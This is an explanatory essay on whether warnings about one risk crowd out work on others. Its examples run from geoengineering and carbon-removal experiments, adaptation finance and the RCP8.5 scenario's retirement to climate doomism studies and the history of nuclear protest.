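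*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) tested whether reading about solar geoengineering affects people's willingness to act on climate change. It measured donations because people may click on a message without giving anything up. The 2,284 American participants first read about solar geoengineering, climate change in general or an unrelated topic, and could then donate money they earned during the experiment to climate charities. The study also recorded clicks on climate petitions, support for a carbon tax and intentions to reduce emissions. It found no significant effect of reading about geoengineering. Because an experiment can miss an effect if it has too few participants, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data are precise enough to rule out any effect above a chosen size. These tests ruled out a meaningfully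 large effect.

Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a study of 2,509 Americans, *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*. Balanced information about solar geoengineering left average support for cutting emissions unchanged, and may have raised it among people who had been less supportive. It also tended to make people see climate change as a daunting problem that nobody could solve without cutting emissions. People may take a proposal to dim the sun as a sign of how serious climate change has become.

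The main contrary evidence comes from an online experiment with 984 American adults, published in 2017. Participants who read about carbon removal in general, about machines that capture carbon from the air, or about burning plants for energy and storing the carbon tended to see climate change as less of a threat. People who saw less of a threat supported mitigation less. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about planting forests did not have this indirect effect, and it directly increased support for mitigation among conservatives.

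This is an indirect effect, and an indirect effect need not reduce support overall. The calculation splits the total effect of an article into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b),

where a is how much the article changes the sense of threat and b is how much support changes with each point of threat. Suppose an article lowers the sense of threat by 0.2 points and each point goes with half a point of support. The indirect effect is then −0.1. If the article also raises support by 0.1 in some other way, for instance by making the problem seem solvable, the total is zero. In the experiment, positive direct effects did offset part of the indirect losses in some cases. The estimate of b is also weaker than that of a. The researchers decided at random who read which article, but they could not decide at random who felt threatened, and conservatives may both feel less threatened and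 oppose climate policy for political reasons.

The experiment suggests a plausible way a technical fix could weaken support, but the larger experiments suggest that the net loss of public support is small or absent when the information is balanced. Oil executives and ministers have no duty to be balanced, however, and the exceptions Merk and Wagner found were among the extreme messages.

### What governments can do without changing anyone's mind

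None of these experiments included governments. Emission targets depend on ministers, officials, modellers and companies, some of whom gain from delay and could postpone cuts even if voters remained as worried as before.

Duncan McLaren, a British researcher on climate policy, has argued that governments or companies may abandon or delay emission cuts because they expect to remove the carbon later. This is called mitigation deterrence. A plan can formally replace cuts with removals that later fail to happen. Removal projects can also cause emissions, as when oil companies inject captured carbon dioxide into old wells to force out more oil. And the prospect of future removal can make a difficult cut seem less urgent, even if no plan formally replaces that cut.

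Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and promises to bring its net emissions down to 20. It plans to cut emissions to 50 and remove the other 30 with carbon removal machines. If the machines remove only 10, net emissions are 40, twice what the country promised. An opinion poll would not have detected the problem, because voters' support for the target could have stayed the same throughout. The example is plausible because many of the computer scenarios in which warming stays below 2°C rely on large amounts of carbon removal later this century.

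Deterrence is hard to prove, though, because it depends on what would have happened without the promise of removal. If the country in the example would never have cut its emissions below 50 anyway, the promise displaced no cuts and only hid a coming failure. McLaren and colleagues have proposed separate targets for cuts and removals. The country would then have to promise 50 units of cuts and 30 of removals, and could not present a shortfall in one as progress in the other.

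Adaptation is less open to this kind of substitution. A sea wall does not count towards an emissions target, so a government cannot report one as an emissions cut. Ministers can still use sea walls as an excuse to cut emissions less, and we can learn little from the experiments about how often they do. Adaptation can, however, compete with mitigation for money. At the 2024 climate summit in Baku, governments agreed on a goal of $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035, which covers both and reserves no fixed share for either. A dollar for one can therefore come out of the other, and adaptation has usually received less.

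### How much money adaptation gets

The table gives the public money for adaptation that developed countries send to developing ones, together with the goals and the estimated need.

| | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| 2019 | about 20 |
| 2022 | 28 |
| 2023 | 26 |
| 2024 | 28.2 to 31.7 |
| Goal for 2025, set in 2021 | 40 |
| Expected in 2035 if governments meet the tripling goal | 85 to 120 |
| Estimated need in 2035 | 305 |

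The 2019 figure is half the goal set at the Glasgow summit in 2021. Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the gap in finance for climate adaptation* reports that governments promised there to double the 2019 amount, to $40 billion by 2025. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from the *Adaptation Gap Report 2025*, the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual comparison of money and needs. The rest come from its 2026 edition, as reported in Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). The two editions do not match exactly. allAfrica (2026) puts the rise from 2023 to 2024 at only $1 billion, so UNEP has presumably revised the 2023 figure or restated it in newer prices.

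Governments agreed in Brazil in 2025 to triple adaptation finance by 2035. This would bring it to between $85 billion and $120 billion, only 20 to 29 per cent of the $420 billion needed that year. Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026) also gives the need as $305 billion, which appears to be the same estimate before inflation. That figure leaves out what private companies will need for their own protection, which could double the total.

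UNEP's gap measures how much useful adaptation nobody is paying for, so we can't use it to estimate how much would have been funded without the taboo.

### Other reasons for the shortfall

Something other than the taboo has been keeping adaptation finance low. Negotiators had begun to treat adaptation as a separate subject in 2007, and Gore changed his mind about it in 2008. If the taboo had been the main obstacle, funding should have risen a good deal after that, but in 2024 rich countries' adaptation finance was still only about a tenth of the estimated need for 2035.

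Donors most likely favour mitigation over adaptation because of who benefits. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so Germans share in the benefit when Germany pays for a solar farm in India, whereas nearly all the benefit of a German-funded flood wall in Bangladesh goes to Bangladeshis. A donor that cares even partly about its own citizens will lean towards mitigation even without a taboo. Rich countries do protect themselves. The Netherlands finished a huge storm-surge barrier near Rotterdam in 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol, because it protected the people who paid for it.

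Private investors have a similar reason to prefer mitigation, because a flood wall usually earns no revenue, unlike a solar farm, which sells electricity. Private funding for the kinds of adaptation that developing countries plan is about $5 billion a year, and most of these projects are of a type that governments normally pay for.

The UN's rules also made adaptation harder to fund. The UN climate convention defines climate change as change that human activity causes on top of natural variation. According to Pielke, the Global Environment Facility, which managed the convention's funds, would therefore pay only for the part of the harm that human-caused climate change had added. If a poor country wanted a $10 million flood scheme and climate change accounted for a fifth of the expected damage, it could apply for $2 million. It first had to work out that fraction, which was expensive, and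 then find the other $8 million elsewhere. Least developed countries complained in 2004 that this made the money almost impossible to get.

Pielke shows how odd the rule is by asking students to imagine that a slightly brighter sun was causing the same warming. The treaty's definition would not count this as climate change, but people on the coast would still want houses that could withstand a hurricane. Rich governments' wish to limit what they owe explains the rule better than any fear of weakening mitigation does. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters created another obstacle in the negotiations by tying help for victims of climate change to compensation for lost oil sales.

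The taboo may still have done some harm while it lasted, by discouraging people from starting funds and learning how to run them. A generous guess is that adaptation finance would have run five years ahead of its actual path without the taboo, in which case rich countries would have given about $28 billion in 2019 instead of $20 billion. An extra $8 billion a year would have paid for a lot of storm shelters and drainage, but it is less than 3 per cent of the estimated need for 2035. Donors' interests and the funding rules probably account for much more of the shortfall than the taboo does.

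Discussing floods only as a reason to cut emissions can also do harm that doesn't appear in aid budgets, because people may overlook causes of flooding unrelated to emissions. Pielke and colleagues gave the example of the Philippines, which recognised the danger from rising seas but neglected excessive groundwater pumping, a cause of sinking coastal land. Restricting the pumping would have reduced the flooding whatever the rest of the world did about carbon dioxide, and it would not have needed money from a climate fund.

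## The RCP8.5 scenario and climate doomism

Environmentalists avoided discussing adaptation because they feared it would make climate change look manageable. Climate researchers, meanwhile, argued over whether they gave a worst case too much attention. For more than a decade, many of them worked with a scenario called RCP8.5, in which the world burns far more coal than it does today, and some described it as the future to expect if governments did nothing. Critics objected that it was crowding out likelier futures, while other researchers thought science still neglected catastrophic outcomes. When scientists retired the scenario in 2026, opponents of climate policy used the decision to attack the whole field. That damaged the field's credibility, which is a different harm from one risk crowding out another.

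### What the 8.5 measures

Climate modellers can't predict how much greenhouse gas people will emit, so they agree on a few scenarios and simulate each one. In 2011 they adopted four, called Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). The number in each name is the radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Forcing is the imbalance that added greenhouse gases and other changes create between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, before the planet warms in response. For carbon dioxide alone, a standard approximation is

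forcing = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀),

where C is the concentration in the air and C₀ is the concentration before industrialisation. Doubling the concentration gives a forcing of 3.7. A forcing of 8.5 requires almost five times the pre-industrial level, if other greenhouse gases count as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Each doubling eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, although the oceans delay part of that warming beyond 2100.

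RCP8.5 describes a populous world with low incomes, slow technical progress and no new climate policy. In this scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that people even turn coal into vehicle fuel after oil runs short.

The designers of RCP8.5 meant it to be a high case. According to Kopp (2026), in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, its forcing was at the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy that researchers had published by September 2007. Published scenarios are cases that modellers found interesting, not a random sample of possible futures, so this ranking doesn't mean that RCP8.5 had a 10 per cent chance of happening. A later scenario, SSP5-8.5, kept the same forcing but described a richer world with energy-intensive lifestyles.

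### From high case to "business as usual"

RCP8.5's designers contributed to the confusion. Their 2011 paper, quoted in *Forecasts of the trend in global-mean temperature to 2100* (2020), called it a "relatively conservative business as usual case". The scenario was also the only one of the four pathways without policies to limit emissions, so anyone comparing the four saw only one no-policy scenario. Modellers had published many others, some with emissions as low as those in RCP4.5, but they weren't among the four that climate scientists used.

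RCP8.5 also seemed less far-fetched in 2011 than it does now. Global emissions had grown by 30 per cent in a decade, clean energy was expensive and there were hardly any electric cars. Hausfather and colleagues put much of the misunderstanding down to poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

The label spread from research into planning and politics. *Weathering Adaptation* (2019), a paper on planning electricity grids, described RCP8.5 as a "business as usual" trajectory in which emissions kept rising at current rates for the rest of the century. The White House complained that the US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment, published in 2018, relied largely on the most extreme scenario. Scientists and journalists mostly replied that the report covered other scenarios too. A writer for Common Dreams (2018),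 a progressive news site, thought this reply was too timid and wanted scientists and journalists to say that current trends matched the worst case.

Curry (2018), a climatologist who often criticises mainstream climate science, correctly wrote that RCP8.5 was an extreme scenario and not business as usual. By 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had accepted that such high emissions were unlikely. *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024) quotes the IPCC's statement that their likelihood "is considered low in light of recent developments in the energy sector".

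### The argument over whether to keep using it

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome. Clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off, so the scenario was becoming less plausible every year. Hausfather and Peters did not object to studying it as a worst case.

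Ritchie and Roger Pielke Jr., who had earlier criticised the taboo on adaptation, made a harsher complaint. They argued that misuse of the scenario had become a failure of research integrity, because each new paper could cite earlier ones to justify treating RCP8.5 as normal. A study that compared RCP8.5 with a low-emission future and called the difference the benefit of climate policy would greatly exaggerate that benefit.

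Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020. Warming depends mainly on total carbon dioxide emissions over time, so they compared totals instead of annual rates. Total emissions since 2005 were within 1 per cent of those in RCP8.5. They also found that, of the four pathways, RCP8.5 was the closest to the total expected by 2050 under existing and announced policies, which made it useful for planning over the next few decades.

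The match up to 2020 is weak evidence, because the four pathways had barely separated by then. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match up to 2050 depended on high projected emissions from land use, such as forest clearance, while fossil fuel emissions were already falling behind the scenario's. Even a good match in 2050 would be little evidence about the second half of the century, when RCP8.5 depends on burning enormous quantities of coal.

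Later estimates support the critics on emissions. Kopp cites projections from Resources for the Future, an American research institute, that put median forcing in 2100 at 5.1, with a 90 per cent range of 3.3 to 7.1 and only a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding 8.5. But these figures depend on judgement. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) notes that researchers had not agreed on how likely different emission levels were.

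### Do researchers study catastrophe too little?

In "Climate Endgame" (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected the possibility that climate change could cause societies to collapse or even drive humanity extinct. They wanted more research on how warming might lead to famine, extreme weather, war and disease, and on how one of these could set off another. They thought scientists had avoided the subject partly because the Paris Agreement directed research towards warming of 1.5°C and 2°C, and partly because scientists dislike sounding dramatic.

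Their case for studying unlikely outcomes comes from ordinary risk management, in which the size of a loss matters as well as its probability. Suppose a country has a 50 per cent chance of losing 8 units of income and a 5 per cent chance of losing 100. The expected losses are 4 and 5, so a government that prepared only for the likelier loss would ignore more than half of its expected damage.

Matthew Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks, and that research already relied too heavily on extreme scenarios. The two complaints are more compatible than they sound, because researchers can assume extreme emissions and still ignore the most extreme consequences. They might write a thousand papers using RCP8.5 to calculate how rainfall or crop yields would change without ever asking whether a food shortage could start a war.

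### Did RCP8.5 displace likelier futures?

Counting papers by scenario seems to support Pielke and Ritchie, who found nearly 17,000 papers from about a decade that used RCP8.5, about 4,500 of which connected it with "business as usual". But counting by temperature supports Kemp. Florian Jehn and colleagues searched IPCC reports for mentions of different amounts of warming and found that the reports covered 3°C and above less than its likelihood warranted, and that their focus had moved over time towards 2°C and below.

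Both counts can be right, because a simulation that ends above 4°C first passes through 2°C and 3°C, and many researchers use it to study those lower levels. The US government's 2023 Fifth National Climate Assessment often reports effects at 1.5, 2, 3 and 4°C, regardless of when the world gets there. Kopp points out that simulations with high forcing provide more data for this, since more of the models reach each level. A paper that names RCP8.5 may therefore be about a quite likely amount of warming, so the count of 17,000 overstates any displacement.

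Still, the conditions for displacement existed. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) explains that full climate models take so much computing power that modelling groups can run only a few scenarios. Everyone who needs local projections then depends on which scenarios they choose. *Weathering Adaptation* describes how data for California were readily available only for RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, because a 2015 review had picked those two when data for the others were less complete. On the estimates Kopp cites, Californian planners therefore had one scenario a little below the most likely forcing and another far above it.

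Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, defends the use of RCP8.5 in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (2026), but he also gives a further reason to suspect displacement. Researchers could study extreme warming by combining moderate emissions with a climate that responds strongly to them, but Dessler writes that such studies are rare compared with those using the 8.5 scenarios. Researchers who wanted to study a hot future already had the 8.5 scenarios and didn't need to construct another.

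It is hard to say what modellers would have done without RCP8.5. Some would have used a moderate scenario, and others might have invented an equally extreme one, as an earlier generation had done. RCP8.5 probably reduced the number of studies of moderate scenarios but did not prevent them, since the groups that ran it usually ran RCP4.5 as well. Mislabelling RCP8.5 did clearer harm, because it led readers to mistake a worst case for a forecast even when the likelier case appeared in the same paper.

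### The scenario's retirement

In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design of the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, which will inform the IPCC's seventh assessment. They wrote that the emission levels in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. Its replacement, named High, has the highest emissions they judged plausible. It describes a world in which nationalism and regional conflict grow, countries abandon their climate policies and the spread of clean energy slows. Van Vuuren and colleagues gave none of the scenarios a probability.

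*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) ran the highest scenario from each generation through the same simple climate model, so that differences between models would not affect the comparison.

| Highest scenario | IPCC reports that used it | Warming in 2100, °C (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2001 and 2007 | 4.6 (3.5–6.1) |
| RCP8.5 | 2013 | 4.9 (3.7–6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2021 | 4.6 (3.5–6.2) |
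| High | Seventh assessment | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |

The High scenario has emissions of about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, half as much as SSP5-8.5. The Medium scenario, which assumes policies stay at their 2025 level, has emissions of about 2,810 billion tonnes and leads to 2.9°C of warming.

Current policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming than the old worst case, RCP8.5, but Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that difference to cleaner technology and policy. The rest is warming that was never likely to happen. He and his colleagues estimated the 0.7°C by comparing current policies with the average of the published no-policy scenarios, which reached about 3.5°C, instead of with RCP8.5. They acknowledge that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

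### Why lower emissions can still bring high warming

Emissions are only one reason why the future temperature is uncertain. Scientists also don't know exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or how much of the carbon people emit will stay in the air. A simple formula covers both for carbon dioxide:

added warming = cumulative emissions × warming per tonne.

The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. At the best estimate, the High scenario's emissions add 1.7°C to the warming that had already happened by 2023. The Medium scenario's emissions add 1.8°C if the true figure is at the top of the likely range. Warming under current climate policies could therefore slightly exceed the best estimate for a world that abandons them.

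Dessler tested the same idea with 841 versions of a climate model, all consistent with the warming observed so far. He ran them with the emissions of SSP2-4.5, a middling scenario. About 0.5 per cent of the runs, or roughly four, ended the century warmer than the median run under SSP5-8.5. Warming that high is therefore possible without extreme emissions, but it is about as unlikely as the extreme emissions themselves are by Kopp's figures.

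The risk grows after 2100. Hausfather calculates that the Medium scenario has about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 and a 25 per cent chance of exceeding it by 2150. Under the High scenario, the chance by 2150 is about 60 per cent, and about one run in five reaches 5°C. Thawing permafrost and dying forests could also release more carbon than models allow for. Kopp notes that even the most detailed ones do not fully represent these effects.

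### How opponents used the retirement

On 17 May 2026 President Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE" to RCP8.5 on social media and said the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, called this false because that committee, the IPCC, had made no such admission. The statement about RCP8.5's plausibility came from Van Vuuren and colleagues, whose project designs scenarios for climate modellers. RCP8.5 was never a forecast of emissions. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, found websites using the news to claim that the scenario contained "climate change lies" or was "junk science".

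On 25 August the US Global Change Research Program, which produces the National Climate Assessment, proposed adding caveats to findings in the fifth edition that are based on the highest scenarios. It also told federal agencies not to treat those scenarios as likely, as a baseline or as "policy-relevant", Frazin (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*. The program's director, Matthew Wielicki, has called climate change an "imaginary problem", according to Eos' *A Climate Skeptic Will Oversee the National Climate Assessment*.

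Dessler objected that the assessment had never made the mistake the proposal was supposed to correct. He found 113 mentions of the 8.5 scenarios in 98 passages, none of which called them business as usual. The assessment described them as very high in 84 passages and as high in six, and gave no description in the other eight.

Kopp agreed with the government that the scenario was not a likely future, but disagreed that this made it irrelevant to policy. Engineers design flood defences for storms they don't expect in any particular year, and regulators test whether banks could survive a crash that nobody is forecasting. An agency that ignored the highest scenarios would also lose information about 4°C of warming, which remains possible with lower emissions.

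The government questioned the plausibility of only the assessment's highest scenario. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila's *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (2026) points out that the proposal had no caveat for the lowest scenario, in which emissions fall steeply. By Kopp's figures, that scenario is even less likely than the highest one. The public had only 15 days to comment on changes to a report of about 2,000 pages, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* (2026) says the government would not respond to comments. California and other states called the changes arbitrary and unlawful.

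### Loss of credibility

Even a correct warning can displace work on other risks. Whoever gives a warning can also lose credibility if it turns out to be exaggerated, or if opponents persuade people that it was. Suppose a health department warns of a deadly new flu. If it moves nurses from measles vaccination to flu clinics, flu has displaced measles. If the flu never arrives and parents then ignore the department's advice about measles, the department has lost credibility, even if it didn't move any nurses.

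Extra money can prevent displacement but doesn't restore trust. A loss of credibility can also spread further than displacement, because it affects everything the same people say. Well before 2026, critics of RCP8.5 were using it against more than the studies that relied on it. In *The Fourth National Climate Assessment*, a paper for a conservative think tank in Texas, Bennett (2021) argued that the entire assessment was biased, citing its heavy reliance on the scenario. He wanted Congress to appoint a panel to choose the assessment's authors.

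Yet the mislabelling of RCP8.5 can't explain everything that happened to the assessments. The Trump administration stopped work on the sixth edition and dismissed the staff drafting it in April 2025, a year before Van Vuuren and colleagues published their paper. In summer 2025 it took the earlier editions offline, including the fifth, even though that edition had labelled the scenario correctly throughout. The scenario's retirement gave the administration a better argument for something it already wanted to do.

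The government's tactics don't show whether the public lost trust in climate scientists. Trump's followers may have distrusted them already, just as the politicians who praised adaptation already opposed emission cuts. To show that retiring RCP8.5 reduced scientists' credibility, we would need to survey the same people before and after May 2026, preferably comparing those who heard about it with those who didn't. Without such surveys, a loss of public credibility is plausible but unproven. Calling a worst case a forecast was still an avoidable mistake, and it gave opponents a valid criticism to add to their false ones.

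### Does doom make people give up?

Climate doomism is the belief that it is too late to prevent catastrophe. The climate scientist Michael Mann has argued for years that it is as dangerous as denial. In 2017 *New York* magazine published David Wallace-Wells's "The Uninhabitable Earth", an article about what the worst warming might do. Mann, Susan Joy Hassol and Tom Toles replied in *The Washington Post* that exaggerated accounts of doom could paralyse people who might otherwise act. In his 2021 book *The New Climate War*, Mann added that fossil fuel interests benefit from despair, since people who think nothing can be done will put no more pressure on oil companies than people who deny the problem.

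Mann claims that people who despair stop acting because they think action no longer makes a difference. This differs from displacement, because they have not moved their worry to another danger, and from loss of credibility, because they may believe climate scientists completely.

Many young people say that the situation is hopeless. In a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, published by Caroline Hickman and colleagues in 2021, 56 per cent agreed that "humanity is doomed". The survey doesn't show whether these people do less about the climate as a result, and some of them are probably activists.

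Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested how frightening messages affect behaviour in an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned participants to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read an unrelated text. One intervention presented alarming facts about climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. Others made the problem feel less distant, or asked people to write a letter to someone in a future generation. They then measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share climate information on social media and effort on a task that paid for real trees.

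The task was deliberately tedious. Participants searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each completed page paid for one tree. They got nothing in return and could stop whenever they liked, so the number of pages they completed measured how much work they would do for the climate.

The doom message increased willingness to share information by 12.1 per cent, more than any other intervention. Effects on belief and policy support were much smaller. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 per cent, and the letter raised support for policies by 2.6 per cent. No intervention increased tree planting, and several, including the doom message, reduced it.

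Mann could cite this result as partial support, since frightened people talked more about climate change but did less about it. But despair may not be the reason they did less. Gentler interventions also reduced tree planting, which suggests that some participants ran out of time or patience before they reached the number task. The doom message also described how bad climate change is without saying it was too late to stop it, so it was closer to what Kemp and colleagues want scientists to study than to the fatalism Mann attacks.

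The experiment also measured only what people did within minutes of reading one text. Someone who shares an alarming article today might join a campaign next month, or might give up after reading many more like it. The results are good evidence that fear makes people share a message more readily than it makes them do tedious work, but they don't show whether years of hearing that the world is ending would wear people down.

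## Nuclear fallout, reactor accidents and the arms race

Public fear of nuclear weapons has risen and fallen over decades, so its history shows more about long-term effects than a single experiment can. That history also includes several dangers that could compete for attention, including fallout from weapons tests, deliberate war, reactor accidents, accidental launches and nuclear terrorism. Campaigners and diplomats have complained at various times that one of these was distracting from another.

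### Fallout and the test ban

Fallout is radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that wind and rain bring down elsewhere. American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954 spread it over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. It sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat 85 miles from the test site, and one of them died. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the following year. By 1959 strontium-90, which the body stores in bone like calcium, was appearing in American wheat and milk, and scientists such as Linus Pauling were warning of leukaemia and genetic damage.

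*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how this scare produced a mass movement. Its leading organisation was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which peace activists set up in 1957. A SANE advertisement showed Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known baby doctor, frowning at a little girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to extend a temporary halt to testing.

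There is no sign that fear of fallout made Americans less afraid of war. Someone could have called fallout a distraction even then, because a war would have killed vastly more people than the tests, and a test ban would have left every existing bomb in place. But SANE used fallout to recruit people to the larger cause, and speakers at its 1960 rally in Madison Square Garden called for an end to the arms race itself. In 1959, at the height of the fallout scare, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, though hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles would have frightened people anyway.

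In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty ended most fallout, but it allowed underground tests and did not limit the number of weapons. The negotiators had also discussed a complete ban. According to a book excerpt from Macmillan, those talks broke down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three.

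Boyer notes that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. That comparison exaggerates the increase, since the earlier period included the temporary halt, but the arms race continued. The American stockpile grew from about 28,000 warheads in 1963 to a peak of about 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet stockpile from about 4,000 to about 40,000 by 1986. From 1970 the Americans also deployed missiles that could each deliver several warheads to separate targets. Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

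Feld's second phrase is fair only if continued public anger over fallout would have led governments to agree to something stronger. It might have, but they had just failed to agree on inspections, and both sides wanted new weapons.

### Why protest collapsed after 1963

The movement faded quickly. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in spring 1964, and it disbanded. American magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1965. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent mentioned nuclear war.

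These polls have the same weakness as the climate rankings, since respondents could name only a few problems. But organisations also collapsed and magazine coverage fell, which shows that the change was not just a result of how the question was asked.

Boyer concluded that two popular explanations could not account for why the protests stopped when they did. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought people deadened their feelings about a danger too terrible to contemplate, which he called psychic numbing. Others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Both may have encouraged apathy, but both were also present in the 1950s, when people were protesting.

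His own list is longer. The test ban and later treaties gave an impression of progress, and détente, the easing of relations between Washington and Moscow, made war seem less likely. Once tests moved underground, television had nothing to film. Officials promoted the benefits of nuclear power. Specialists took over the discussion of strategy and taught that large arsenals prevented war. The Vietnam War took up activists' time, and the student radicals of the New Left lost interest in the older peace groups.

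Boyer did not estimate how much each cause contributed, but the dates give some indication. The major American escalation in Vietnam began in February 1965, after much of the decline had already happened. Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noticed the change of mood in January 1964 and attributed it to the end of the Cuban missile crisis, the test ban and better relations with Moscow. Relief therefore explains the start of the decline better than competition from Vietnam does. Some of this relief was reasonable, as Boyer concedes, because a war can become less likely even while the number of weapons grows.

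The Vietnam War better explains why protest stayed weak for so long. In July 1966, SANE's board discussed disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons as item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. According to the minutes, Vietnam had to receive the main emphasis until the war ended. Donald Keys, the executive director, wrote that SANE would much rather spend its time on disarmament, and asked, "But is there any choice?" This is unusually good evidence of displacement because it shows what the staff stopped doing and what they would otherwise have done. SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name in 1969.

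The loss was smaller among younger activists, many of whom had already moved on. Students for a Democratic Society, the main New Left organisation, sent organisers into poor neighbourhoods in 1963 and 1964 and found that residents cared more about rubbish collection than about the arms race. Its leaders also assumed that the government was rational enough to avoid a nuclear war without their help. Without the Vietnam War, many of these students would probably have worked on poverty and civil rights. Other activists were tired after a decade of campaigning, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

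So the Vietnam War displaced some work on disarmament. Concern about fallout had brought people into the movement rather than drawing them away from that work, and many of them left once the treaty had addressed it.

### Did fear of bombs move to power stations?

The physicist and historian Spencer Weart has argued since the 1980s that people's fear of nuclear reactors comes partly from nuclear weapons. In *Images of nuclear energy*, he argues that after decades of stories about mad scientists, mysterious rays and mutant monsters, nuclear energy became a symbol of modern war and of industrial and bureaucratic authority. People who had absorbed these images then applied them to power stations. In Physics World's *Nuclear fear revisited*, Weart describes a good part of the fear of reactors as "displaced fear of nuclear war".

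"Displaced" here is a psychological term. It means that a feeling about one thing has attached itself to another, and the original feeling need not weaken. If Weart is right, fear of the bomb made people more worried about reactors, which is the opposite of what a finite pool of worry would predict.

Weart's theory implies that fear of reactors should fall when war seems less likely. He told Physics World that nuclear fear declined after the 1986 Reykjavik summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, as the Cold War began to end. The reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine had exploded that April, so one might have expected fear to rise. The decline fits the theory but hardly proves it, since people also forget accidents as the years pass.

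In *The rise of nuclear fear*, published in Physics Today, a reviewer questioned whether reactors and bombs are connected mainly by images. They are also connected physically, so people who thought of weapons when they saw a reactor weren't necessarily confused. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for a bomb, and reactors produce plutonium. In its first nuclear test, in 1974, India used plutonium from a research reactor that had been supplied for peaceful purposes.

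Boyer describes an influence in the other direction. In the 1960s officials promised that nuclear power would bring cheap electricity, medical advances and abundant food, and he thinks these hopes muted the fear of weapons. In 1967 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave a speech entitled "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" and answered no without mentioning weapons. Boyer relies on what officials and magazines said, and he has no survey showing that it calmed readers. His account is still compatible with Weart's, because in both, feelings about reactors and feelings about bombs tend to rise and fall together.

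### Three Mile Island and the nuclear freeze

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though little radiation escaped. The following year the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote "A Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This proposal became the basis of the nuclear freeze campaign. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York against the arms race.

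The accident did not prevent a large movement against weapons, and it may have helped it. Peace Magazine gives three reasons for the revival of protest in the late 1970s: contamination from power plants had renewed nuclear fears, the end of the Vietnam War had freed peace groups to return to the subject, and the Cold War was getting worse again. Forsberg's appeal built on the work of groups such as Mobilization for Survival, which opposed both nuclear weapons and nuclear power. People who joined because of a nearby reactor would therefore have met organisers who also worked on disarmament.

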